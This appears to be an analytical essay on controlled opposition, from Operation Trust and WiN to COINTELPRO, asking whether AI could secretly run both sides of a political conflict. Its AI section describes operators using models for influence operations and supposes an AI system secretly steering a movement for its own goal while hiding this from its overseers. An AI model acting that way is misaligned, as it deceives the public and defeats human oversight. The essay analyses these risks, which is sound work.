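# Could AI Systems Secretly Create the Political Movements They Appear to Oppose?

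## Controlled opposition and the question about AI

Controlled opposition is a party, movement or protest group that publicly opposes the power that secretly directs it. That power is usually a government, but it can also be a company, a rival party or a foreign state. The textbook case is Operation Trust, a monarchist underground that the Soviet secret police ran in the 1920s. Social media later made a cheaper form possible. In 2016, a Russian agency used Facebook pages to call for both a protest in Houston and a counterprotest.

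Both operations needed staff who could write in other people's voices and keep invented identities consistent for months. AI language models can do much of that work. This raises the question of whether a government, a firm, or an AI system acting for its own ends could secretly create or steer both sides of a political conflict.

Activists also commonly use the term to insult rivals they find too mild, often with no evidence beyond the mildness. A usable definition has to be stricter and require that the group publicly oppose a power that secretly directs it. Several related practices meet only part of this definition.

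Astroturfing means making a paid or directed campaign look like spontaneous public support. Schoch, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world*, describe political astroturfing as a hidden campaign in which organisers instruct and reward people who pose as ordinary citizens. Such a campaign usually supports its sponsor, and it becomes controlled opposition only when the fake citizens attack the sponsor. *A Framework for Information Disorder* (2025), a review of the research literature, notes that activism and manipulation become hard to tell apart once an operator draws in genuine users. Coordination by itself does not make a campaign fake. *Trend Alert* (2021) examines Twitter campaigns in an Indian general election in which a political organisation asked volunteers to join a planned programme, and finds little reason to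 doubt that the volunteers meant what they posted.

In infiltration, an undercover agent or informant joins a group that someone else founded. The agent may only report to a handler, the officer who recruits, pays and instructs the agent. An agent provocateur also pushes the group into acts that harm it. The sociologist Gary Marx, in *Ironies of Social Control*, calls this "covert facilitation" when authorities deliberately use hidden or deceptive means to encourage rule-breaking. He distinguishes it from escalation, in which heavy-handed policing sets off offences that nobody planned, though the two can look the same to onlookers.

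Some regimes openly license opposition parties. *Political oppositions beyond liberal democracy* describes autocracies that divide their opponents into a "systemic" part, which they allow to stand in elections, and a part that they shut out. In *Managing Opposition in a Hybrid Regime*, March (2009) studies what he calls parastatal parties, which a state controls partly or completely. His main case, Just Russia, falls between open and secret control. The Kremlin official Vladislav Surkov initiated the party in 2006, and Vladimir Putin admitted helping to create it. The Kremlin's role was therefore public, but outsiders could not verify which Kremlin faction wanted what from the party.

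### Presence, influence and control

Outsiders can be involved in a movement to different degrees. Presence means having agents or fake accounts in the movement, influence means changing some of what it does, and control means deciding what it does. People who allege controlled opposition tend to prove presence and then assume control.

The Ku Klux Klan shows how wide that gap can be. Marx (1979), in *External Efforts to Damage or Facilitate Social Movements*, cites an estimate from Senate hearings that paid FBI informants made up 2,000 of the Klan's 10,000 members and 70 per cent of one year's recruits. The Klan declined, and Marx thinks government intervention worked better there than elsewhere, but he also thinks the Klan might have declined without it, more slowly and with more deaths.

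The FBI's operation against William Albertson, a Communist Party official in New York, is an example of influence without control. The bureau planted forged papers that made him look like an informer, and the party expelled him. In a memo, the FBI celebrated the turmoil that followed. It had brought about one important decision but gained no say over the party's programme.

Marx gives several reasons to be cautious about how much influence agents have. Infiltrators have to look loyal, so they often supply skills and labour that the movement would otherwise lack. Secret agents who did not know of each other sometimes spied on and provoked one another, so a movement could contain many agents without anyone coordinating them. Radical groups also split and fade without infiltrators. Movements did not suddenly become more effective when the FBI stopped its domestic intelligence work between 1924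 and 1936, and they did not flourish after the cutbacks of 1975. These comparisons are rough, since much else changed in those years, but they count against the idea that agents usually decide the outcome.

Even the founder of a group can lose control of it. In 1989 Nigeria's military ruler, General Babangida, openly founded two parties, one "a little to the left" and one "a little to the right", with identical headquarters and money from the regime. March recounts how rich patrons then used the parties to serve their own networks. When the left-leaning party's candidate, Chief Abiola, won the 1993 election, the army refused to recognise the result and arrested him, which would not have been necessary if the regime had controlled both parties.

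Proving that outsiders control a group therefore requires evidence that they gave it instructions and that the group followed them when it would otherwise have done something else.

### Why a power would want its own opponents

The most obvious motive for controlled opposition is information, since a group that attracts dissidents provides a continuing supply of their names. Marx reports that the FBI, though hostile to the Communist Party, acted to keep it in its traditional form when it might have reorganised under a new label, presumably because a familiar organisation is easier to watch.

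A controlled group can also absorb money, votes and effort that would otherwise go to a real opponent. US authorities in the 1960s and early 1970s created Communist, student and Klan-type groups, which could compete with the genuine ones for members and funds. Surkov made the same argument about votes to politicians whose party later merged into Just Russia, telling them it was better for discontented voters to come to them than to go to "destructive forces". Regimes that hold elections have another reason to keep a controlled opposition, because a contest with visible losers makes the winner look legitimate.

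Agents with other motives need the group to behave badly. They can discredit a cause by committing offences that the public will blame on it, or split it by setting up a rival group and encouraging the quarrel. They can also give the police a reason to act against it. Marx describes authorities who encourage a group so they can punish it later. The International Center on Nonviolent Conflict's *How Agent Provocateurs Harm Our Movements* (2021) attributes the damage to lost unity, lower participation, poorer planning and the breakdown of nonviolent discipline.

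These aims require different kinds of group, because a group must attract people to absorb supporters but repel them to discredit a cause. If someone treats both moderation and extremism as signs that a movement is controlled, nothing the movement does could count against their theory.

The method also carries risks for the power that uses it. March points out that voters stop seeing an over-managed opposition as an opposition, while a loosely managed one may escape its control. Funding can also help groups that the funder did not intend to support. The CIA funded the moderate National Student Association, and Marx suggests that the money may have helped build the networks on which the later student movement relied.

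### Three versions of the question

With AI in the picture, the question divides according to who is in charge.

People may use AI to run both sides of a political conflict. A state service, a consultancy or a campaign sets the aims, and AI models do the writing, the conversation and perhaps some of the planning. Parts of this already happen. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a French advertising agency, LKM Company, that used Claude to rewrite the same news stories in opposite ideological directions for different audiences. Supplying articles to opposing camps falls far short of running a movement in either.

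An AI company or a government could create its own opponents to shape policy on AI itself. In a hypothetical case, a company might secretly fund its wildest critics so that lawmakers dismiss the sober ones, or steer a campaign for rules that only large firms can afford to follow. AI is the subject of the dispute here, but creating the opposition need not involve using AI. Evidence could come from funding records, leaked messages and sworn testimony. A developer's report on misuse by its customers is little evidence of the developer's own conduct.

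An AI system may also secretly direct a movement against AI to pursue a goal that no developer or user gave it. This would be controlled opposition in the strictest sense. The system would need to keep that goal over time and hide what it was doing from the people who run it as well as from the public. Evidence about human misuse can show whether AI systems have the skills to do this, but not whether any system has such a goal.

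### How an operation is built, and what the claim requires

An influence operation is an organised effort to shape public opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The operator is the person, organisation or AI system that directs it. Operators speak through personas, which are invented identities with their own names, histories and styles. They also build outlets to publish material and accounts to amplify it. LKM's network had about 70 fake news sites, 70 matching accounts on X, and more than 250 other accounts for commenting. Some operators add a front group, an organisation that hides who founded, funds or directs it. In a case that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, the operator copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and used its name to publish state-written human-rights reports. Platforms use the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour for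 accounts that work together while misleading others about who runs them.

Investigators divide this work into phases. Schneier (2019), in *Toward an Information Operations Kill Chain*, borrowed the idea from computer security, where listing the steps of an attack shows defenders where to interrupt it. Nimmo and Hutchins (2023), in *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations*, set out a ten-phase model that begins with acquiring assets such as phone numbers and email addresses, disguising them, gathering information about the target, and planning.

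An AI agent is an AI model that uses software and carries out a series of steps with little human input. Anthropic found one in an operation that it linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, the MEK. Files of stored instructions, including approved sources and banned words, let the agent keep producing content without a person directing each session. Anthropic thought the human participants were probably directed centrally but could not verify how far that direction went, so investigators may be unable to tell influence from control even when they can read the operator's prompts. If an operator instead uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run independently, the developer has no record of the use.

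The claim that AI could secretly run both sides of a political conflict requires five steps:

1. Produce credible personas. People who deal with them for weeks, including suspicious people, take them for real.
2. Recruit real people. They join, give time or money, and turn up. Likes and follower counts are poor evidence, because the followers may be fake too.
3. Steer their decisions. The group does things that it would not have done without the operator.
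4. Run the opposing side as well. The same operator manages all of this in the other camp, and nobody connects the two.
5. Stay hidden long enough to matter. For an election that may be a few weeks, for a movement several years.

The claim requires all five steps, so its probability is the product p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where each factor is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones succeeded. As an illustration, if every factor were 0.8, the product would be about 0.33. Because the factors multiply, strong evidence about personas cannot make up for weak evidence about recruitment. Success at recruiting and steering also makes it harder for an operator to hide, since each recruit could become a witness and each instruction could leave a trace. Steering a single existing movement would require less, so it is more plausible.

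### Spread, effect and the kinds of evidence

The usual yardstick for influence operations is the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, sorts operations by how far they travel beyond their own accounts:

- Category One: one community on one platform.
- Category Two: one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
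- Category Three: several communities on several platforms.
- Category Four: mainstream media pick the material up.
- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence.

Anthropic placed LKM in Category Two, with at least 8,913 articles published and little visible response from real readers.

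The Breakout Scale measures how far an operation spreads. Brookings' interview with its author, *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*, presents it as a way to gauge impact without measuring changes in people's behaviour. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), from the French think tank SKEMA Publika, holds that only such changes count as an effect, and only when compared with an estimate of what would have happened anyway. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale fits operations that seek virality better than it fits others. Controlled opposition often doesn't seek virality. A fake dissident circle of thirty people in one chat group would rank only in Category One, even if all thirty went to prison because of it.

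No single kind of evidence covers all five steps. Secret service archives hold instructions and handlers' reports, so they can document steering. But agencies exaggerate their own influence. In a 1969 memo about shootings and unrest in San Diego, quoted by Marx, an FBI official conceded that no specific bureau action could be credited with the situation, but still attributed a substantial amount of the unrest to the bureau's programme.

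Platform data can show that one operator ran accounts in opposing camps and how many users responded, but rarely why somebody went to a march. AI developers sometimes catch an operation while its operator is still building it, but they lose sight of it once the content leaves their service. Persuasion experiments can provide the comparison that SKEMA Publika asks for by randomly assigning some people to see the material and others not to, but they are usually short and take place outside any real movement. The main evidence about AI systems with goals of their own is how models behave in staged tests.

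Detection studies measure how often common control leaves traces. Schoch and colleagues found that on average 74 per cent of the accounts in an astroturfing campaign had posted or reposted the same message as another account within a short time. Twitter had disclosed nearly all of those campaigns, so the figure is weak evidence about campaigns that Twitter never noticed. Courts are well suited to establishing who gave an order because they can compel documents and question witnesses under oath, but they can act only after somebody has noticed enough to bring a case.

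## Archive evidence: movements that state services created

State services have founded opposition groups several times, and enough files, memoirs and histories have since come out to show how they did it. Operation Trust is the most famous of these groups, and later writers have embellished its story the most.

### Operation Trust

Much of what English-language writers repeat about the Trust goes back to an informal CIA study from 1969. Gates (1988), then the agency's deputy director, sent a copy to a Hoover Institution researcher with a letter describing it as a digest of unclassified historical material. The study relies for some of its best scenes on Lev Nikulin, a Soviet writer whose semi-fictional book about the operation came out in the 1960s. *The 'Trust' The History of a Soviet Provocation Operation* (Wraga, 1950) is an older account that does not draw on Nikulin. Wraga had headed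 the Russian desk of Polish intelligence, so he knew the operation from its victims' side but also had a motive to present his own service as the one that saw through it.

Russia's foreign intelligence service published its version of the Trust operation in 1997, reportedly from 38 volumes of files. *The Trust*, a book chapter by Thomas Rid, notes that the Russian and American versions overlap on many important details. That agreement is weaker evidence because the American version depends heavily on a Soviet writer.

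The target was the Russian emigration, more than a million opponents of the Bolsheviks who had left after the civil war. Their organisations in Berlin, Paris and the Balkans still had officers, some weapons and plans to restore the monarchy. The Soviet secret police, called the Cheka until 1922 and then the GPU, wanted to learn those plans and to stop the émigrés from sending saboteurs or persuading foreign governments to intervene again.

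Its opening came in November 1921, when Alexander Yakushev, a former tsarist official who now managed waterways for the Bolsheviks, stopped in Tallinn on a work trip, partly because of a love affair. He told a former White officer there that many people inside the Soviet administration secretly opposed it. The officer wrote about this to the Monarchist Council in Berlin. The Cheka got hold of the letter and soon had Yakushev in a Moscow cell, where he expected to be executed. He agreed to work for his captors. Wraga and Nikulin give different accounts of the recruitment, but in both the Cheka appealed to his patriotism. Wraga adds that Yakushev had come to hate the émigrés, whose carelessness had nearly got him shot.

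He then represented the Monarchist Association of Central Russia. In letters it posed as a business called the Trust, with communists as its "competitors". Historians still disagree about whether the Cheka invented it. Wraga thought so, and described Yakushev as the only real monarchist in its leadership. The CIA's compilers thought that a small genuine group already existed, because former tsarists who feared arrest would not have trusted a completely new one. If they were right, the Trust began as infiltration and became controlled opposition once police officers held the leading posts. Fleishman's history of the operation and the émigré press, *В тисках провокации* (In the Grip of Provocation, 2003), dates the operation from 1922 to 1927.

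An envoy told the émigrés that the Trust had about 400 members. Wraga names roughly half a dozen police officials and agents at its core. The Trust's nominal chairman, the tsarist general Andrei Zayonchkovsky, took the post because the GPU threatened to execute his daughter, and he did nothing in it. The Trust also had sincere believers, though their number is much less certain. Maria Shults, a relative of the émigré general Alexander Kutepov, worked for it for years without realising who ran it.

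Yakushev made his first trip as the Trust's "foreign minister" in November 1922. He told the Monarchist Council in Berlin that Bolshevism was decaying from within and that the Trust would handle all work inside Russia. He warned that émigré raids or a foreign attack would only rally Russians around the regime. His handler, GPU counterintelligence head Artur Artuzov, had instructed him to name Grand Duke Nikolai as the only acceptable future leader and to support the Grand Duke's own opinions.

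In August 1923 Yakushev repeated those opinions to the Grand Duke at a three-hour meeting in Paris. *The Trust* (Harris, 1985) dates the meeting to early 1924. A general whom the Grand Duke knew from the tsar's court came along to vouch for Yakushev. The visit gave Yakushev enough standing to reach a working agreement with Kutepov, who believed that only terrorism could bring down the Bolsheviks.

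The Trust next made contact with foreign intelligence services. From the available documents, the CIA's compilers could confirm contacts with the Estonian, Polish, Finnish and British services. A Soviet disinformation bureau wrote most of what the Trust passed to them, with enough accurate detail to make the rest believable. The Trust asked for little money. It mainly wanted help with communications, so an Estonian diplomat in Moscow carried its letters in the diplomatic pouch, while people crossed the border at "windows" that the GPU controlled. Wraga thought that the low price did much of the damage, because services that received sealed envelopes from Moscow almost every week saw no reason to pay for dangerous independent work and neglected their other sources.

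### Two captures and a guided tour

The GPU also used fake opposition to capture individuals. Boris Savinkov, who had organised assassinations during tsarist rule, now directed an anti-Bolshevik underground from Paris. He detested monarchists, so the GPU could not use the Trust to lure him. Instead, it invented a separate group of "Liberal Democrats" that supposedly lacked only a leader. GPU officers took its leading posts and gave away genuine but outdated military documents to convince Savinkov's Polish contacts.

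Savinkov refused to see the group's envoy until one of his followers had inspected the group in Moscow. The GPU staged that inspection too, and arrested Savinkov soon after he crossed the border in August 1924. For a time, the GPU ran fake opposition groups for two camps that loathed each other. No operator in the other cases came as close to running both sides of a conflict.

The Trust trapped Sidney Reilly, a British agent who had plotted to overthrow the Bolsheviks in 1918, through people who believed it was genuine. Shults wrote to him in January 1925 about business opportunities in Russia. That summer Yakushev won over Kutepov's sceptical representative in Helsinki by getting the man's brother out of Russia. In late September Reilly agreed to visit for a few days, crossed the border through a "window" and never came back. Harris gives 5 November 1925 as the likely date of his execution,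 with a question mark, while Wraga had heard that he spent several years in prison.

Reilly's disappearance damaged the Trust's reputation, and the GPU tried to repair it by hosting a visitor and letting him return home. Vasily Shulgin, a prominent monarchist journalist, crossed the border on 23 December 1925 to look for his missing son. (Wraga, whose dates are shaky in several places, puts the trip a year later.) Trust members managed the whole tour, and Shulgin came away convinced that Russia was reviving and that the Trust was powerful. Yakushev suggested that he write a book about the trip. Shulgin feared that a book would endanger his hosts, so he sent the draft to Moscow for checking. According to Wraga, Artuzov himself read the proofs. The book came out in early 1927.

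### Doubts about the Trust, and its end

Some émigrés had never believed any of it. Three representatives of General Pyotr Wrangel, the last commander of the White armies, met Yakushev in 1922. One, Chebyshev, told his colleagues that Yakushev was a Cheka stooge, because his monarchism was too pat for a man who had lived for years under Soviet rule. Another asked how such a large conspiracy could survive among so many secret police agents, and Yakushev replied that the questioner was out of touch with conditions in Russia. The third, Shulgin, believed Yakushev. Wrangel never agreed to a meeting.

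Polish intelligence had firmer grounds for suspicion. By early 1925, Wraga recalls, a special bureau had compared the Trust's reports with material from reliable sources, which gave no sign that the Communist Party was losing ground to nationalists. A frontier officer kept reporting that the Trust's people behaved oddly. The Polish representative in Tallinn began to read the Trust mail that passed through his hands, and was astonished by its contradictions and by how careless a supposedly hunted organisation was about security. When the Poles took these doubts to Kutepov, he was indignant. Soon afterwards a rumour spread among the émigrés that Soviet agents inside Polish intelligence were sabotaging the monarchist cause.

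The best test of the Trust came in 1926, when Józef Piłsudski, the new war minister, thought that his intelligence service relied too heavily on it and ordered the service to demand the Soviet mobilisation plan. Yakushev, who usually agreed to anything, objected that the Trust had nobody in the right office and would need a lot of money for bribes. The Poles guaranteed the money, and the documents arrived several months later. Piłsudski returned them marked "Counterfeit". His analysts needed several more weeks to discover that the plan relied on false figures for the capacity of Soviet railways. The test worked because the Poles chose the question and could check part of the answer without the Trust's help.

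On 13 April 1927 Eduard Opperput, one of the Trust's leading agents, fled to Finland with Shults. He then revealed that the GPU had controlled the organisation from the start. Whether he had really changed sides remains unclear. He urged the émigrés to resume terrorism, helped to plan their raids and joined one himself that summer, after which the Soviet authorities announced his death. But a 1928 official Soviet account of the raid did not mention him, and according to one report he was then working as a Soviet agent in China. Roth (2025), in *The Trust*, thinks these details favour the theory that he was a provocateur. If he was, the GPU closed an operation that many already distrusted, and did so in a way that further demoralised the émigrés.

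It is also hard to say how far the Trust steered the people it deceived. Opperput boasted that it had kept the émigrés from terrorism for several years. But Wrangel already dismissed raids as "pinpricks", and most émigrés were too poor and divided to mount any. Harris notes that Kutepov, who did want raids, kept sending some agents into Russia without telling the Trust.

The historian Richard Spence, whose work Roth summarises, studied the papers of Felix Dzerzhinsky, the head of the secret police, and concluded that the legend of the Trust had been more successful than the operation. One internal report from 1924 emphasised how few resources the GPU had, and another from 1925 was in effect a plea for the Trust to continue. Spence also denies that the Trust ever gave the GPU control over the émigrés' activities. Roth finds this too harsh, since Savinkov and Reilly walked into the trap despite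 their doubts. The two views are compatible, because the GPU controlled the Trust and influenced some émigrés through it, which is different from controlling their activities.

### The false command of WiN

After the Second World War, the Polish security service used a similar method, this time attracting a good deal of Western money. WiN (Wolność i Niezawisłość, or Freedom and Independence) was a real anti-communist underground founded in September 1945. The security service had broken up four successive WiN commands by the end of 1947, but a fifth then appeared and lasted longer than any of them.

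Dąbrowski explains in *Zaplątani w operację „Cezary”* that the security service had invented this fifth command under Soviet direction. It wanted information about the exiles who supported WiN and a way into the CIA's networks in Central Europe. The operation, codenamed Cezary, depended mainly on two agents, Stefan Sieńko and Henryk Wendrowski, who was also a security officer. Unlike Yakushev, they could use the name, record and centres abroad of a genuine organisation, so the service had to fake only WiN's leadership inside Poland.

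The CIA and its British counterpart sent money and equipment for sabotage, and the security service collected both. Polish History's *Kroków siedem do końca*, a review of a book that draws on the service's own files, lists radio stations, cash and several hundred kilograms of gold. At the then-official price of 35 dollars an ounce, each hundred kilograms would have been worth about 112,500 dollars. That much gold is possible, but the figure deserves some caution because the regime had a strong motive to exaggerate what it had taken from the CIA.

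The false command was also useful at home. The security service had trouble getting informers into the remaining partisan bands, which quickly replaced their losses. Fundacja Pamiętamy's *Obszar Narew* describes how, early in 1952, the service decided to create another fictitious command, for WiN's "Central Area", while also pursuing a partisan unit whose leader went by "Huzar" and running a large military sweep. A false headquarters can avoid the need to place an informer in a suspicious unit, because the unit may report to the headquarters of its own accord. It also means that some of the movement's members are real. It is harder to establish how many people followed the fifth command in good faith than who ran it.

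The service shut the command down itself at the end of 1952. According to Polish History, it did so mainly because it feared the Americans would expose the operation. It then used the closure for a propaganda campaign that mocked the CIA and set the exiles against one another. Frydrych-Dominiak (2022), in *70. rocznica zakończenia operacji „Cezary”*, adds that the operation destroyed what remained of WiN, and that secret police schools still taught it as a model in the 1980s. The regime had publicized the result but kept the method secret, and the details became public only after Poland set up the Institute of National Remembrance, which holds the files.

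### The Marxist–Leninist Party of the Netherlands

Democracies have done this too. From 1968 until the early 1990s, the Dutch security service, the BVD, ran a pro-Chinese communist party to spy on China. A foreign Maoist leader could hope for conversations in Beijing that were closed to Dutch diplomats. The party was controlled opposition in the full sense, although the BVD's aim was not to influence Dutch politics.

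The party's leader throughout was Pieter Boevé, who called himself Chris Petersen. He had joined the BVD in 1955, after attending a communist youth festival in Warsaw, and spent years building a believable past before he had a party to lead. As international secretary of an existing Marxist–Leninist group, he made contacts in China and Albania. In 1966 he started his own paper, *De Kommunist*, against his comrades' wishes. They expelled him, and he then formed his own party. The quarrel probably made the new party more believable, because far-left groups often split.

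The secret came out in 2004, when a former BVD officer, Frits Hoekstra, published his memoirs. The party is usually said to have claimed about 600 members but had only around a dozen genuine ones, who did not know that the BVD was behind it. Chinese officials reportedly contributed money. These details come from people who took part, and they are less certain than the outline of the story.

### A Just Russia

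The Kremlin was far more open about A Just Russia, which also had millions of real voters. Three smaller parties, Rodina, the Pensioners' Party and the Party of Life, merged to form it on 28 October 2006. Its leader, Sergey Mironov, already chaired the upper house of parliament, which was unusual for an opponent of the authorities.

Earlier that year Surkov had told politicians from Mironov's Party of Life that Russia had one large party of power, United Russia, and lacked a "second leg" to shift its weight onto when the first went numb. His remarks became public within months.

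The party claimed 400,000 members in 2012. Official election results are a better guide to its reach, although they come from the state that sponsored it. It won 7.74 per cent of the vote and 38 seats in 2007, then 13.24 per cent and 64 seats in 2011, with about 8.7 million votes. Between those elections United Russia fell from 64.3 to 49.3 per cent. These results are roughly what one would expect if the party were absorbing voters who left United Russia, as intended. They would also fit a party that was slipping out of the state's control, and there were signs of that. Mironov had lost the chairmanship of the upper house in May 2011, and after the December election some of the party's deputies joined the street protests against the result.

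It is hard to trace how much say the Kremlin later had over the party's candidates, money and votes in parliament. In May 2000 the newspaper *Kommersant* published what it presented as a leaked plan for the presidential administration. The plan proposed a directorate that would openly assist political parties while secretly bringing them under control. The leak was anonymous, so it is weak evidence of what officials later did. Its drafters also saw no need for a pro-Kremlin party, but the Kremlin went on to create one. A Just Russia still exists, with Mironov again at its head. Its history shows that a state can sponsor an opposition with mass support, but not that it can do so unnoticed.

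### What made the deceptions work

The Soviet, Polish and Dutch operations all began with a small staff. Much of the work was done by people who did not know whom they were working for, such as Shults, who recruited more persuasively than a paid agent could have. The operations became harder to manage as they grew. Wraga writes that by 1927 the GPU had split the Trust into about fifty separate "legends", each with its own cover story, to keep them from interfering with one another.

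The people deceived were far away, and they wanted the story to be true. Émigrés who had lost a war heard that they would recover their country without fighting for it. Intelligence officers got answers to almost every question they asked. Wraga said of the émigrés that "man will believe that which he wishes to believe", though he blamed the professionals more.

Distance also let the operator control how outsiders checked its claims. The GPU controlled the Trust's letters, border crossings and guided visits, as well as the inspection that Savinkov insisted on. Confirmation that seemed independent often was not. Intelligence chiefs trusted Yakushev because émigré generals recommended him, and larger services deferred to the services of countries bordering Russia, which they considered experts. Yakushev's representatives also stirred up rivalry between the services, making them less willing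 to compare what they knew.

A Just Russia had none of this protection. Its voters lived in the country where it operated, and journalists and rival politicians could watch its leaders every day. That may be partly why the Kremlin did not try very hard to hide its role.

AI could supply the small staff cheaply and keep fifty cover stories consistent more easily than the GPU did. It would be less help in controlling how people check what they hear. Online groups whose members never meet recreate some of the distance the GPU had, but their members can still ask for something they can verify elsewhere, as the Poles did in 1926.

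## Archive evidence: real movements that agents steered

Joining an existing movement saves a secret service the work of inventing one, because the movement already has members, money and a history. But an agent gains influence by working hard for the cause, which helps the movement the service wants to weaken. Police services in Russia, the United States and Britain all had this problem, and some lost control of the people they were paying.

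### Zubatov's unions and Father Gapon

Sergei Zubatov headed the Moscow branch of the Okhrana, the tsarist secret police. He thought most workers cared more about wages than revolution, and that the revolutionaries would lose their support if police-sponsored unions won better conditions. From 1901 he set up legal unions in Moscow. In Minsk he encouraged the founding of an Independent Jewish Workers Party to compete with the Bund, an underground Jewish socialist party. These groups only partly fit the description of controlled opposition, because they opposed employers rather than the tsar and many people knew of the police connection.

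The unions attracted real workers, who expected results. When members struck at a French-owned factory in Moscow, the owner complained and the finance ministry took the employers' side. In July 1903 activists from Zubatov's organisation in Odessa helped to start a strike that spread across the city. The government dismissed Zubatov soon afterwards.

Georgy Gapon, a priest who had worked with Zubatov, built his own Assembly of Russian Factory Workers in St Petersburg, with official approval and some police money. He told the police enough to keep their trust. But in March 1904 he and a few worker activists secretly agreed on a programme that included political freedoms and an eight-hour day.

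That December, the Assembly took up the case of four members who had reportedly lost their jobs at the Putilov engineering works. The resulting strike grew to more than 100,000 workers within weeks. On 22 January 1905, Gapon led a march to present a petition to the tsar. Estimates of the crowd's size range from 7,000 to 50,000. Soldiers fired on the marchers and killed between 143 and 234 people. The massacre, known as Bloody Sunday, set off the revolution of 1905.

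The American historian Walter Sablinsky argued in his 1976 study of Bloody Sunday that Gapon used police protection for his own aims. This fits the events better than Soviet historians' usual portrayal of Gapon as a police provocateur, since the authorities did not want the march and had ordered his arrest the day before.

Gapon fled abroad, returned, and resumed contact with the police. In 1906 a group of Socialist Revolutionaries hanged him in a cottage outside the capital. Pinhas Rutenberg, who organised the killing, always said he had acted on the orders of Yevno Azef, who was himself a police informant.

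### Azef and the Combat Organisation

In 1893, Azef offered to inform on his fellow students for 50 roubles a month. He later helped unite scattered revolutionary groups into the Socialist Revolutionary Party. The party's Combat Organisation assassinated officials, and Azef took it over in 1903 after the police arrested its founder. His deputy was Boris Savinkov, whom the Soviet secret police lured back to Russia two decades later.

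In July 1904 the Combat Organisation killed Vyacheslav von Plehve, the interior minister, whose ministry was paying Azef. The following February it killed the tsar's uncle, Grand Duke Sergei. Azef directed the planning while still reporting to the police. He betrayed enough revolutionaries to make himself valuable to his handlers, and the successful assassinations made his comrades dismiss any suggestion that he was a spy.

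Historians disagree about whose side Azef was on. Boris Nicolaevsky's biography from the 1930s says he deceived both employers, mainly for money, though hatred of Plehve may also have played a part. Many Jews blamed Plehve for the Kishinev pogrom of 1903, and Zubatov recalled that Azef, who was Jewish, shook with fury when he spoke of Plehve. Anna Geifman, in a study published in 2000, argues that Azef was a frightened informer who stayed loyal to the police, and that the revolutionaries later exaggerated his treachery. Both sides had reasons to distort the story, since the party could blame a traitor for its failures and police officials didn't want to admit that they had paid the organiser of a minister's murder.

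The police probably came closest to controlling the Combat Organisation in 1906, when it had about 30 members. Alexander Gerasimov, the head of the St Petersburg Okhrana, later described how he and Azef let it hunt the prime minister, Pyotr Stolypin, for months while making sure that every attempt failed. The fighters became exhausted and discouraged. This account relies heavily on Gerasimov's memoirs, and he had good reason to make himself look clever in them. Even if it is accurate, his control did not extend beyond the organisation. In August 1906 a more radical group that had broken away from the party bombed Stolypin's summer house and killed more than two dozen people. Stolypin survived, but in 1911 another police informant, Dmitry Bogrov, used a ticket from the police to enter a Kiev theatre and fatally shot him there.

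By 1908, Vladimir Burtsev, a revolutionary journalist who specialised in exposing police agents, suspected Azef and needed someone from the police side to confirm it. That September he joined Alexei Lopukhin, a former director of the police department, on a train in Germany and laid out his evidence for hours until Lopukhin admitted that he knew Azef as an agent. The party had been about to condemn Burtsev for slander. Savinkov defended Azef, his old chief, but party members checked Azef's alibi for a visit to Lopukhin and found it was false. Azef fled, and the party denounced him in January 1909. A Russian court later convicted Lopukhin for his part in the exposure.

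### COINTELPRO

The FBI relied much more on disrupting movements from outside. COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", began in 1956 by targeting the Communist Party. The bureau added the Socialist Workers Party in 1961, the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups in 1964, black nationalist groups in 1967 and the New Left in 1968.

Much of what is known about the FBI's COINTELPRO program comes from a Senate investigation led by Frank Church. The Church Committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976), a staff report based on FBI files and testimony, counts 2,370 approved actions out of 3,247 proposals. More than half targeted the Communist Party. About 28 per cent of the bureau's efforts aimed to set members of a group against one another or to make enemies of groups that might have been allies.

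Anonymous letters were a common method. In January 1969 the FBI's Chicago office wrote to Jeff Fort, the leader of a street gang called the Blackstone Rangers, warning him that the Black Panthers had ordered his murder. The bureau feared that the two groups would join forces, and it anticipated in a memo that Fort might retaliate. The groups never joined forces, but they were already quarrelling when the letter arrived, so it is hard to tell what effect it had.

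The FBI also invented groups. Its informants set up a Klan organisation to draw members away from the United Klans of America, and the bureau paid the organiser's expenses. The new group had 250 members at its height, some of whom did not know about the FBI's role. For at least two years, the bureau also put out newsletters in the name of a "Committee for Expansion of Socialist Thought in America", which had no members. The newsletters attacked the Communist Party from a supposedly more moderate Marxist position. Headquarters also approved a plan to fill a new chapter of a left-wing youth club entirely with informants and imaginary people, but agents never set up the chapter.

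Falsely accusing members of being informers took even less effort. The FBI used this technique, called the "snitch jacket", in all five programmes, and the forged papers used against William Albertson were one example. Sometimes a real informant started a rumour about an innocent member. In other cases the bureau made anonymous phone calls or planted fake informant reports. The FBI also used the technique in groups that had murdered suspected informers, which the Church Committee considered especially dangerous.

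The technique worked because the FBI had many real informants, so members had good reason to be suspicious, and an innocent person could not easily prove they weren't working for the bureau. This complicates any accusation of controlled opposition, because the accusation may itself be part of a covert operation. A movement that expels people on suspicion alone can end up helping the agency that is trying to disrupt it.

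On 8 March 1971 eight activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and stole more than 1,000 documents. They mailed selections to newspapers, and the *Washington Post* published a story after confirming that the files were genuine. The FBI ended the formal programmes that April. Watergate then added to the pressure for a wider investigation (HeinOnline, 2026). The Church Committee found that many targets were nonviolent and that most had no connection with a foreign power.

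The same files are much weaker evidence that COINTELPRO changed the course of these movements. Headquarters expected field offices to report "tangible results", which encouraged agents to take credit for quarrels and resignations that might have happened anyway.

### Britain's undercover police

British police officers spent years living as activists. The Metropolitan Police set up a unit in July 1968 to find out what the organisers of a demonstration against the Vietnam War were planning. The unit was later called the Special Demonstration Squad and operated until 2008. A second unit, the National Public Order Intelligence Unit, started in about 1999.

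The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics* counts 139 officers and more than 1,000 groups. Brian's *The #spycops scandal* counts 144 officers up to 2010. Neither count shows how deeply the officers got involved. Some groups had an officer as treasurer for years, while others had one at a few meetings.

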